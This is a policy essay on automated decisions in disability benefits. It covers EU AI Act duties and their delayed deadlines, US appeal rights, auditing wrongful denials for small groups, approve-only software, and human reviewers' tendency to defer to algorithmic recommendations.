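The European Union's AI Act classes software as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them. It generally does the same for AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, test accuracy, keep records and make sure a person can oversee and overrule the system. Before using such software for benefits, public bodies will also have to assess its effects on people's rights.

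These duties do not include a definition of disability. A developer could therefore comply fully with a system that accurately applied a harsh, pathology-first rule. The Act also exempts software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A company might claim this exemption for a tool that only finds evidence for an assessor, although someone could lose their benefit if the tool missed a passage.

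The Act's main duties were due to apply to benefits software from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The new date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes public benefits, is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards before the duties began. That is a fair reason for the delay, because a duty to examine data for bias means little until someone has specified how to do it. Until then, people claiming benefits have to rely on older laws.

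Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Companies may not use AI to exploit a person's disability and distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. They also may not use it to read emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Quinn had suggested a moratorium on emotion recognition because the software may misread the faces of autistic people or people who have had a stroke.

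### Notice, reasons and support during an appeal

American courts have long required some protection for people whose benefits a government wants to stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it refused to extend this right to Social Security disability benefits. The dissenting justices pointed out that George Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped and all had to sleep in one bed.

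The majority thought mistakes were less likely in disability cases because most of these decisions rely on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports by physician specialists". The court treated its trust in diagnosis as a reason to give disabled people less protection. Later research on how often examiners disagree suggests this trust was misplaced.

Congress has since restored some of the protection. If Social Security decides that a person's condition no longer qualifies, they normally have ten days from receiving the notice to ask for payments to continue through the first stages of an appeal. Medicaid recipients can generally keep a service if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect. In both schemes, someone who loses may have to repay the money, which could deter a person with a good case. Scotland pays short-term assistance, which doesn't have to be repaid, to people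 who challenge a cut to their disability payment, but PIP has no equivalent.

Continued support costs money when the original decision was right, but it protects people before anyone knows what went wrong. Recipients in Arkansas could have asked to keep their old hours, even though they could not have identified the missing code for cerebral palsy in time to save their care.

A useful notice would list the answers the assessor recorded and show how each one changed the result. With such a notice, the Arkansas amputee whom an assessor recorded as having no foot problems could have corrected the error at once. People can't identify such errors from a letter stating only that a person "does not meet medical necessity."

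Some errors can be found only by examining the formula, which companies often keep secret. Quinn argues that governments could use the convention's clause on intellectual property to require disclosure, but that clause concerns access to cultural materials, so the argument is strained. European data protection law is more helpful. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the claim. Claimants need both the explanation and an expert with access to the formula. In Arkansas, the state discovered one of its errors only when the formula's designer calculated a plaintiff's result by hand.

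Individual appeals can also miss a pattern. The Federation of American Scientists notes that civil rights enforcement relies mostly on individual complaints, while an algorithm's harm may be visible only in statistics about a whole group. Its memo proposes that officials use their existing powers over Medicaid insurers to require public impact statements and audits led by nurses. The proposal has no results yet.

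### Measuring wrongful denials by disability

A single error rate can hide very bad treatment of a small group. Suppose 10,000 applicants qualify for a benefit, and 200 of them are deafblind:

| Applicants who qualify | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafblind | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 784 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 864 | 8.6% |

An agency that published only the overall rate would seem to treat people fairly consistently. To find the 40 per cent, it would need independent assessments of a sample that included refused applicants who had not appealed.

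Auditors can study such groups, which are usually said to be too small, by deliberately including more of their members. A random sample of 500 of these applicants would include only about ten deafblind people. The margin of error for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* people is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so with ten people and a true rate of 40 per cent, it would be about 30 percentage points either way, which is almost useless. Assessing 100 deafblind applicants would reduce the margin to about 10 points, enough to show that something was wrong. Auditors could also assess all 200 or combine several years. Quinn accepts that representative data are difficult to collect because disability is so varied, but thinks the difficulty can be overcome.

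Privacy is a more serious objection. Disabled people have good reason to fear records that identify them, since German and American officials once used such records to choose whom to sterilise. But Quinn notes that when organisations delete this information or never collect it, it can become nearly impossible to find out whether they discriminated. An agency could have a separate audit team hold the information without sharing it with the staff who decide claims. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias.

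Binkley and colleagues suggest identifying disabled patients either by asking whether they are disabled or by recording their access needs. A record that someone needs a hoist or an interpreter reveals less than a full medical history and shows the clinic what to provide. People who don't trust the agency may still refuse to answer, and an audit would then miss them.

### Letting software approve but not refuse

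An agency could let software approve clear cases and send all the others to a person. To see what this would cost, suppose that paying someone who doesn't qualify wastes £5,000, that refusing someone who does qualify causes £20,000 of harm, and that a careful review costs £500 and always gets the right answer. If the probability that an applicant qualifies is *p*, the expected costs are:

- approve automatically: (1 − *p*) × £5,000
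- refuse automatically: *p* × £20,000
- send to a reviewer: £500

Automatic approval is cheapest when *p* is above 90 per cent, and automatic refusal is cheapest only when *p* is below 2.5 per cent. A ban on automatic refusal therefore changes the outcome only for applicants below 2.5 per cent, and adds at most £500 for each of them. The 2.5 per cent threshold assumes that a government values the harm of a wrongful denial at £20,000. If it valued that harm at £2,000, the software would refuse everyone below 25 per cent.

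The calculation also assumes that *p* is accurate. A model trained on diagnosis codes would underestimate *p* for people who rarely see a doctor, which is the best reason for the ban.

California has adopted a version of this rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, software there may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and a doctor or another qualified professional must make the decision. No published study seems to have examined whether wrongful denials have fallen. The law also would not settle a dispute like the one over nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its staff already make the decisions.

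Automatic approval could encourage fraud if people learned which answers or diagnosis codes trigger it. An agency could check a random sample of approvals afterwards to deter cheating and estimate how much money it was losing. Approve-only software may also lengthen the wait for everyone it does not approve if managers use it to justify employing fewer reviewers.

### Missing evidence and self-reported needs

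Software can abstain when a record lacks the evidence for a decision, so that a person asks the applicant for it instead. This only helps if the person asks soon. An agency could set itself a deadline for collecting the missing evidence and pay the applicant a temporary award if it misses the deadline.

As with the autism devices, abstaining can also make a system look more accurate than it is and leave some groups without an answer more often than others. An agency should publish how often its software abstains for people with each type of disability, and what eventually happened to those people.

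Applicants could supply some of the missing evidence by describing the help they need and the barriers they face, and the software could pass their accounts to the reviewer with the medical records. Some might exaggerate, which is one reason to restrict self-declared frailty, as Medicaid will from 2028. If an agency used these accounts to prevent automatic refusals but not to set payments, an applicant who exaggerated would gain only a review.

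### Reviewers who defer to the software

Most of these safeguards depend on a person who is willing to disagree with the software. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Both groups were specialists who looked at the evidence themselves, so a benefits official with a long queue may be even more likely to agree with a score.

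In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty software seem acceptable. Since 2018 European law has generally restricted decisions made solely by software if they have serious effects. Nominal human oversight does not always avoid this restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a disability score that officials almost always follow.

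An agency can make reviewers less likely to defer to the software by having them record their own judgment before they see its recommendation, and by never setting targets for agreement with it. It can also mix in test cases where the software's recommendation is known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. This takes staff time, but without it the agency can't tell whether reviewers are checking the recommendations or just approving them.
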